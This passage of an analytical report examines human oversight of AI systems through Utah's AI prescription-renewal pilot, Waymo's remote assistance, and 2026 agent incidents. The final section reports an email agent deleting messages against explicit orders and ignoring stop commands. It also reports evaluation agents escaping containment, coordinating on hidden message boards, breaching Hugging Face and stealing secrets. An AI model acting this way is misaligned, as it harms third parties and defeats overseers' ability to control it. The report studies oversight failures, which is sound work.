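Press reports differ from the agreement on two of these figures. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis by the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello, gives the same figure. The drug list has nine classes, so Becker's version would have required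 about nine times as much checking. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every renewal. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may reflect a later change.

The agreement also sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Doctronic must report measures such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it doesn't have to reach a particular rate. Utah was stricter with Nolla Health, whose agent prescribes acne treatments under an agreement the state announced in October 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), two physicians review each of Nolla's prescriptions in the first phase. To advance, the agent must match the physicians' decisions at least 95%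 of the time and never miss a case that needs immediate escalation.

### Results so far

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, so physicians were still deciding on every renewal. The state published results for the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

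| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Found it overcautious | 9 |

Physicians thus agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew. Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The company did that study itself, on a different task, and the lower figure from the pilot is more relevant.

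Neither press account gives the number of renewals, which determines how precise the 91% figure is. If the agent had recommended 100 renewals, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way; with 1,000, it would be about two. The length of phase 1 suggests that either fewer than 250 patients had used the service in seven months or the state kept physicians in the loop for longer than the agreement required.

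After about three months, the Office published a safety update on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, and the Office mentioned no safety complaints, only customer-support questions. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases where physicians disagreed with the agent, and it rated none of them worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the page does not describe. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

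### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose that physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can easily fail to turn up in 250 cases. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean run at least one time in 20 is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

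which is close to p = 3/n when n is large. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and p is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. This is the highest number compatible with the evidence at the usual confidence level, and the true number could be far lower, even zero. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in phase 2 would reduce the limit to 0.24%, or 240 errors in 100,000 renewals.

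The staged design limits the harm while evidence accumulates. If the error rate were 1.2% and each patient had one renewal, about 12 of the 1,000 patients in phase 2 would receive a seriously wrong renewal before a physician looked at it. Going straight from 250 patients to the whole state would put many more patients at risk.

#### What the rule assumes

The calculation assumes that the physicians recognise every serious error. If they recognise only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(cn).

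| Share of errors physicians catch | Limit after 250 clean cases | Errors per 100,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 2,400 |
| 13.6% | 8.8% | 8,800 |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who were approving coding commands. Physicians reading a patient's answers may do much better, but nobody has published their catch rate.

The rule also assumes that later cases resemble the early ones. If patients requested all 192 drugs equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one of the five drugs in the blood-thinner class. Seven cases without an error leave an upper limit of about 35% on the error rate for that class (using the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for such a small n). So finding no errors in the first 250 cases could provide very little evidence about the drugs most likely to cause serious harm. Checking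 250 patients in each class, as the press reported, would have lowered the limit to 1.2% for every class if no errors were found.

Patients with several prescriptions may give physicians more than 250 renewals to check, but if the agent misinterprets a patient's kidney disease, it may repeat the error for each of her drugs. Ten renewals for one patient are therefore weaker evidence of the agent's accuracy than one renewal each for ten patients.

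The rule also does not cover people who set out to deceive the agent, since there may be none among the first 250 patients. Attackers who find a method that works can repeat it.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of escalations overcautious. The company also hopes to add drugs to the list. Either change would make the earlier results less informative, because the agent would be handling cases it had previously escalated or refused. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

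### Whether the physicians find the errors

The physicians held back 9% of the agent's recommended renewals, about three times the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, so they do not seem to approve everything by reflex. But like any override rate, the 9% does not measure how many bad renewals they let through.

The physicians also judge each case on the information the agent gathered. If a patient forgets to mention that a specialist stopped her drug, and the dispensing records don't show it, the agent recommends a renewal and a careful physician may well agree, because both lack the same fact. This problem is different from approval fatigue, and more time per case would solve it only if the physician used the time to obtain the patient's file or call her.

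Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind these results, and the company needs good results to reach the later phases. Physicians may also come to expect that they will agree with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician looked at the renewals for which the first had requested more information, and usually disagreed with the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%.

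This way of counting can only raise the figure. A fair test would also have a second physician review some of the renewals the first had approved, and count the cases where she objected. The choice between 91% and 97% could decide whether the agent advances, because Nolla's requirement is 95%.

In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, state officials reported that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This suggests that the agent's recommendations are within the normal range of medical opinion, but it doesn't show that they are correct, particularly when everyone is reading the same incomplete information. The officials also announced an independent evaluation and a check of the reported data. The check would confirm the percentages, but to measure the catch rate, evaluators would have to plant wrong renewals or compare approved ones with the patients'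 full medical files.

### What sampling can catch

In phase 3, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals. If 100 of 100,000 renewals in a year were seriously wrong, the sample would contain five to ten of them on average, and no Doctronic physician would review the others unless someone raised a concern. The sample reviews would therefore catch at most 10% of these errors on average, however carefully the physicians read. Reviews would be monthly, so a patient might finish a 30-day supply before anyone noticed the error.

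Sampling is better for measuring the error rate than for stopping individual errors. A 5% sample of 100,000 renewals is 5,000 cases. If the physicians correctly found no errors in them, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.06%, far below what phase 1 could establish. Sampling can also reveal that a new version of the agent is worse than the previous one if the physicians recognise its errors, though the company would still have to act on the finding.

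Other safeguards would remain. Doctronic has a language model review every interaction. Pharmacists see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any time. A pharmacist may know the patient and notice a dangerous combination of drugs, but she has no particular reason to know about a recent blood test either.

Sampling would also save physicians less time than the 5–10% figure suggests. If the agent still escalated 28 of every 100 requests, physicians would handle those plus a sample of four to seven renewals, or about a third of all requests. The escalated cases would presumably also take longer than average. Doctronic could save more time by making the agent less cautious, but the scheme's safety would then depend more on how well the agent judges difficult cases.

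### The case for the scheme and the objections to it

The state's argument is based on how poorly renewals work now. The Office cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The agent can answer at any hour, and Becker's reported a fee of $4 per renewal. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician. Mello adds that doctors who renew prescriptions by email do unpaid work on top of a heavy administrative load, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

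The Office also cites estimates that patients' failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of these deaths could be due to expired prescriptions, so the figure is a poor guide to how many lives the agent might save. The Office reported no robust evidence of benefits after three months, because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases.

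On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had consulted them only after the launch. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at each renewal, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

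The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. This reply answers the objection only for phase 1. The American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review in its letter, but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of approval. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

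The best reply to these objections is that conventional renewals often get little scrutiny too. The Office describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with only a limited review of each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. If that is the alternative, an agent that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement, even if it falls short of the careful reassessment the Board describes. However, nobody has published a comparison of error rates. The Office also concedes that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency doctors is incomplete, because they can talk to patients face to face. Missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

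The criticism led to changes. In May the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical files or have a free video appointment, though patients could decline both. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythm, and adding safeguards for other risky drugs. For example, the agent would ask patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding, and a physician would have to see them after about 90 days. The state's slides later listed better access to records, clearer procedures for certain drugs and the removal of one unnamed drug, presumably flecainide. Officials and the Board have also formed a joint working group.

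Utah has approved a second agent for general renewals, made by August AI. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that it starts with about 148 drugs, beginning with those of lower risk. If physicians check each group of drugs before the company adds the next, this approach avoids treating a clean record on vitamins as evidence that the agent can safely renew blood thinners.

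### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic, but the agreement leaves patients free to sue. It also makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring the agent and requires the company to cover claims against the two state offices involved. According to Becker's, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the agent to the same standard as a physician.

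In phase 1 a physician approves the renewal, and the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal might therefore have a claim against the physician as well as the company. The physician can refuse the renewal or ask for more information, so she has some control as well as responsibility.

In phase 2, the physician reviews the renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy. She could be at fault for missing an error she might still have corrected, but she could not have prevented the agent from issuing the renewal. In phase 3, she may never see the renewal, even though her name is on the prescription. The state has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. This agreement protects her licence but does not settle whether the patient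 can sue her.

Responsibility therefore shifts towards Doctronic as physicians do less. Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company will bear the same responsibility as a doctor, because courts have not yet had to decide. The agreement does not answer the question, which general liability law would settle.

When the Office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. The Office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. The state's slides later listed updated terms "to clarify liability", but did not give the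 new wording.

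## Remote assistance for robotaxi fleets

In the last phase of Utah's plan, physicians would see only the renewals that the agent escalates and a small sample of the rest. Robotaxi companies already run fleets on a similar principle. A driverless car completes its trips by itself and contacts a person when it is unsure. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has about 70 people on duty to support some 3,000 cars. This is one of the largest on-the-loop deployments with published staffing figures, so it is a good test of how many cars one person can support. The comparison with software agents is limited because driving is a single physical task, and public authorities license robotaxi fleets and investigate their failures.

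Much of the detail comes from letters to Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote staff. All seven replied, including Waymo and Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. The letters are the companies' own accounts, and they leave out several of the figures he asked for.

### What a remote assistant does

When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of remote assistants. According to Waymo's letter, the request goes to an assistant certified for that type, and the car decides whether to use the answer. The exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to the pool and may help a different car. Some requests are simple checks on whether a car is clean or occupied, while others are for a suggested path around an obstacle. The car keeps control throughout, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast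 majority of its requests before an assistant has answered.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup point. The car stops and sends a remote assistant a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past the blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays put if something is in the way.

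In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so a delay in the connection is much more dangerous. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. It has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but has used it only in training.

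By Baum and Laux's test, a remote assistant's role depends on what the car does while it waits for her answer. She is in the loop for a manoeuvre if the car will not move until she answers, and closer to on the loop if it drives on and may still use her advice. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests. "On the loop" therefore overstates their supervision, because a car that is confidently wrong does not request help, and no assistant is watching who could object.

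### Seventy assistants on duty

Waymo (2026) gave the staffing figures as of 17 February on its blog, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the same numbers from the replies to Markey. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing.

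On average, a car gets its answer within "a matter of seconds", including the time the assistant needs to look at the scene. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way from the American centres and 250 from those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report on the replies, treats the longer delay as a drawback of the overseas centres. The extra tenth of a second adds little to an answer that takes several seconds, though it could matter in remote driving. The report also objects that the staff in the Philippines need only a local driving licence, although Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where the cars operate.

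Assistants must pass a test for each type of request, and they practise on recordings of real events. Waymo retrains them every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have had further training. Team leads check a sample of answers for correctness and speed. Waymo could presumably use these checks to work out how often its assistants are wrong, but it has not published a figure. An outside audit in 2025 found that the programme followed the industry's best-practice guide, but this does not show how accurate the answers are.

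Dividing 3,000 cars by 70 assistants gives about 43 cars each. The number in practice is probably lower, because some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If a car in service averaged 15 mph, about 1,590 would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. Waymo treats the actual ratio as confidential. The company declined to give the figure to San Francisco's supervisors at a hearing in March 2026, according to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026).

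### How many cars one person can support

The usual formula for fan-out comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It uses two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, I, is roughly the time a person spends on the robot when it needs her. Each cycle lasts N + I minutes, and she is busy for I of them, so one robot takes up a share I/(N + I) of her time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of her time:

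F = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

Suppose a car can drive for 42 minutes before it needs one minute of help. The car takes up 1/43 of an assistant's time, so one assistant can support 43 cars. These example times are chosen to match Waymo's ratio of cars to assistants, because the company doesn't publish its rate of help requests.

Fan-out can rise for reasons that have little to do with good supervision. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can leave a robot alone for longer if it works more slowly. They also warn that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Waymo's short, self-contained questions should limit this effort. People may prefer some overlap between requests. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help for automated vehicles at road works, participants were more satisfied with two requests at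 a time than with one, though they were alert and rested.

A fan-out of 43 also leaves the assistant no spare time. If each of her 43 cars needs her for one minute in 43, an average of one car needs help at any moment. But by chance, two or more will need her at once about 26% of the time, and all but one of them must wait.

A shared pool of remote supervisors reduces this problem because a free colleague can take the second car. Suppose 3,000 cars run into difficulty independently of each other, and an average of 53 need help at any moment. The chance that more than 70 need help at once is about 1%. At that average, each car needs help for about one minute in every 57, somewhat less than the one in 43 that would keep 70 supervisors constantly busy. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses a similar calculation to find the smallest team of remote supervisors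 that keeps the risk of a shortage below a chosen level.

Sharing a pool of remote assistants across a fleet relies on cars having separate problems at random times. The pool copes poorly when one event causes the same problem for hundreds of cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that they could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

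Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's public utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, and one car can stop several times.

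The backlog could not have been predicted from a daily average. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, spread evenly over 11 hours, fewer than 11 assistants could have handled them. The backlog must have come from requests bunching together, checks taking much longer than a minute, or too few assistants being free for this type of question. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which.

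The fan-out formula shows how quickly capacity can disappear. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Minutes alone | Minutes per request | Fan-out | Cars 70 assistants can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 42 | 1 | 43 | 3,010 |
| Requests take twice as long | 42 | 2 | 22 | 1,540 |
| Every car needs help at frequent dark signals | 4 | 1 | 5 | 350 |

In the third case, 350 cars would occupy the whole pool, leaving nobody for the other cities that share it.

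Stopping is usually safer than proceeding on a guess, but hundreds of stopped cars can also cause harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance. Staff called the company at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymos obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire.

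Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. The city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to it, including one that took 53 minutes. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold. At the March hearing, Waymo also blamed the surge in assistance requests for the slow answers on the hotline. The same event had therefore made it harder for the cars to get help and for the city to get them moved. SFMTA cautions that its records undercount the incidents and cannot be used to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage.

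Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need rules on how operators use remote assistance. More staff might not have been enough, because some robotaxis were blocking others. An analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that someone may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

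Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also tells its cars when a region has lost power, so they ask less often. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. So Waymo relaxed a human check at least partly because people could not keep up with it. The 7,000 crossings may justify the change, but only if the assistants' answers seldom stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo does not report how often they did.

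*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) describes robots that decide for themselves whether to join the queue for the operator or carry on alone. Carrying on saves waiting time but risks a failure. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead tracks how busy its assistants are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of cars available for rides.

### A school bus in Austin

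Three weeks after the power cut, at a quiet time, a Waymo car sent a query to remote assistance and, by acting on the answer, illegally passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

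At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. A Waymo robotaxi with no passengers approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by, and a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

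In most of the cases so far, people failed to catch an agent's mistake, but here the car was acting correctly until a person's answer led it to do the wrong thing. A catch rate, the share of an agent's mistakes that people catch, would not count this kind of failure.

The wording of the question may have played a part, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one without active signals. The NTSB has not said what the assistant saw or why they gave that answer.

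Waymo says in its letter that the car can reject advice, but Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on this assurance. The assurance is more convincing when an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. In this incident, the car requested a fact that it could not establish with confidence, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. A more cautious rule would keep the car stopped, or send the question to a second assistant, whenever a "No" contradicts evidence from the car's own cameras. Waiting for a bus to finish loading is a minor delay compared with the risk to a child.

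Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images. The assistant probably had a US licence, because they were in Michigan and the staff who hold foreign licences are in the Philippines. The images could have been outdated.

#### Who was responsible

The NTSB recorded that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but it had not determined the probable cause when School Bus Fleet blamed the assistant in the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The investigation was still open, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

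The remote assistant controlled one answer, and it is fair to ask them to explain it. Waymo controlled far more, since it wrote the question, chose what the assistant could see, trained the staff and let a single reply decide the matter. In its letter to Markey, Waymo also describes its driving system as "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". If it accepts that description when its cars drive well, it should also accept it in the school bus case.

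Other incidents also suggest that the fault lies with the company. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. The Oltorf Street case came a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another pass in Austin on 25 March. Retraining one assistant would not fix a problem that keeps recurring across the fleet, and the common tendency to blame the nearest operator could delay the repair.

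### What the safety record can be credited to

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did in the same areas. That would be a large benefit if correct, but the figure is the company's own and depends on how well the comparison matches the roads and conditions in which the cars drove. It also covers only crashes, so it excludes the school bus and delayed ambulance incidents.

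Little of this record can be credited to the assistants. Waymo says that requests to them are not meant to help avoid collisions, since the car has to brake or swerve before anyone could answer. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). According to the NTSB, a remote assistant helped after the collision by calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

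Assistants may prevent some crashes indirectly, by guiding cars around closed roads or emergency scenes. To estimate this effect, outsiders would need to know how often cars request help, how often the responses change what the cars do, and how many responses are wrong. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Waymo says its cars now request help less often per mile. Its high ratio of cars to assistants therefore seems to come mostly from cars rarely needing help, and the crash record is much stronger evidence for the driving system and its operating limits than for human supervision.

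### From cars to software agents

Software agents could also send many requests at once, because many of them run on the same model and depend on the same services. One faulty update could make thousands of them stop and send the same question. A company that staffs for an average day would then have a backlog like the one in San Francisco. It could test for this by sending its overseers a burst of practice requests, and it could copy Zoox by running fewer agents when the overseers are busy. As in the Austin case, an agent that sends an unclear question to the right person may still get a wrong answer.

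The high fan-out of robotaxi fleets is harder to transfer to other AI agents. Most adults can recognise a school bus in a few seconds, whereas judging an agent's work often takes expertise and time. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues needed nearly four minutes per answer. At that pace, an agent that could work alone for 42 minutes would have a fan-out of about 11, even before counting the errors its overseer missed.

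A car that is unsure what to do can also usually pull over, and it can only do harm where it is. A software agent can pause too, but it may leave a database half changed. It can also run hundreds of commands on many systems in the minutes before someone looks. Finally, robotaxis make their mistakes in public. Cameras on the bus recorded the illegal pass, and dispatchers logged how long they had waited on hold, so investigators did not have to rely on Waymo alone. When a software agent makes a mistake inside a company's own systems, there may be no bystander to report it.

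## When nobody noticed in time: the agent incidents of 2026

A robotaxi that is unsure requests help, and one that blocks an ambulance prompts a phone call. People who oversee software agents often get neither. An overseer needs some signal that an agent has gone wrong, and then she has to see it, decide to act, and have a way of halting the agent. Each stage adds to the time to stop:

time to stop = delay before a signal + delay before someone sees it + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect

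A long delay at any one stage is enough to make supervision ineffective. An alert sent within a second is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday. In the incidents of 2026, the long delays occurred at different stages, and in the smallest incident the overseer noticed the problem while it was still happening.

### An inbox in February

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, was running an agent called OpenClaw on her own Mac mini. She told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, quoted in Willison (2026). She had put herself in the loop, since the agent was supposed to get her approval before archiving or deleting any email.

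The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and wrote "Do not do that" a minute later. At 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the order in capitals, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

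Yue explained that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of the conversation to make room, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The approval step existed only in that instruction, so once it was gone, Yue was on the loop without knowing it. A limit outside the agent, such as a mail permission that lets it read messages but not delete them, would have survived compaction.

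Yue did her part as a monitor. The delay came at the last stage, because her messages went to the same agent that had lost her first instruction, and she had to run to a machine to use the control that worked. A stop command is reliable only if it acts on the agent from outside, by ending its process or withdrawing its access, because the agent may not follow a command it has to read.

She called it a "rookie mistake". The same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so more weeks of testing there would probably not have revealed the fault. Utah's early renewals are weak evidence for the same reason if later patients differ from the first ones.

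### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents left their permitted environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production data-processing workers, obtained credentials for several of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

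OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) together make it possible to compare what the agents did with what people knew at the time.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team observed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
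| 27 June | Misused a shared internal service | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found that agents had compromised it and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | Got out again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack |
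| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link and informed Hugging Face |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to explain. Responders had seen a signal from a monitoring tool and traced it to the right evaluation, and they knew that agents were using the service as a message board. They could have ended the run, but the on-call staff advised that this was not required. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Perhaps the activity looked normal because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

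On 5 July people stopped the agents by taking the service offline. They closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the evaluations two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant, although the responders of 27 June had already identified it. The first outside connection after the restart came at 00:06 on 8 July. So even a halt that works can delay agents only briefly if the people who order the restart don't know what the agents were doing.

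Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

#### Who stopped it

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. To prevent this, an overseer would have had to receive a signal, understand it and halt the agents between a Saturday afternoon and early Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Agents don't slow down on weekends as most teams do, and OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed anyone down.

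Staff at Hugging Face, the victim, caught the attack through a combination of security signals, which the company uses a language model to sort. They then removed the attackers and replaced the stolen credentials. Their response may not be the only reason the attack ended, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish.

OpenAI's overseers acted too late to affect the attack on Hugging Face. The attack first yielded confidential data from the company's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping runs eight and a half days later, about six days after the attack had ended. The alert that prompted the response was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

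Even that response took five hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first stops. During that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account shortly before 1 a.m. the next day.

Establishing responsibility took just as long, since an overseer cannot answer for an action until someone traces it to her agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI named its own models on 21 July. Until 20 July, Hugging Face had nobody to hold responsible, and OpenAI didn't know that its models were involved. The two companies made the connection when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored externally, and Hugging Face recognised some of them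 as ones it had already replaced.

Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's own account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's detection and response were outside its remit. Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms the attack and its date, but not what OpenAI's staff saw in May or June. OpenAI had little to gain, though, from inventing warnings that it then failed to act on.

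### What it would have taken to read the messages

The agents left a full record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

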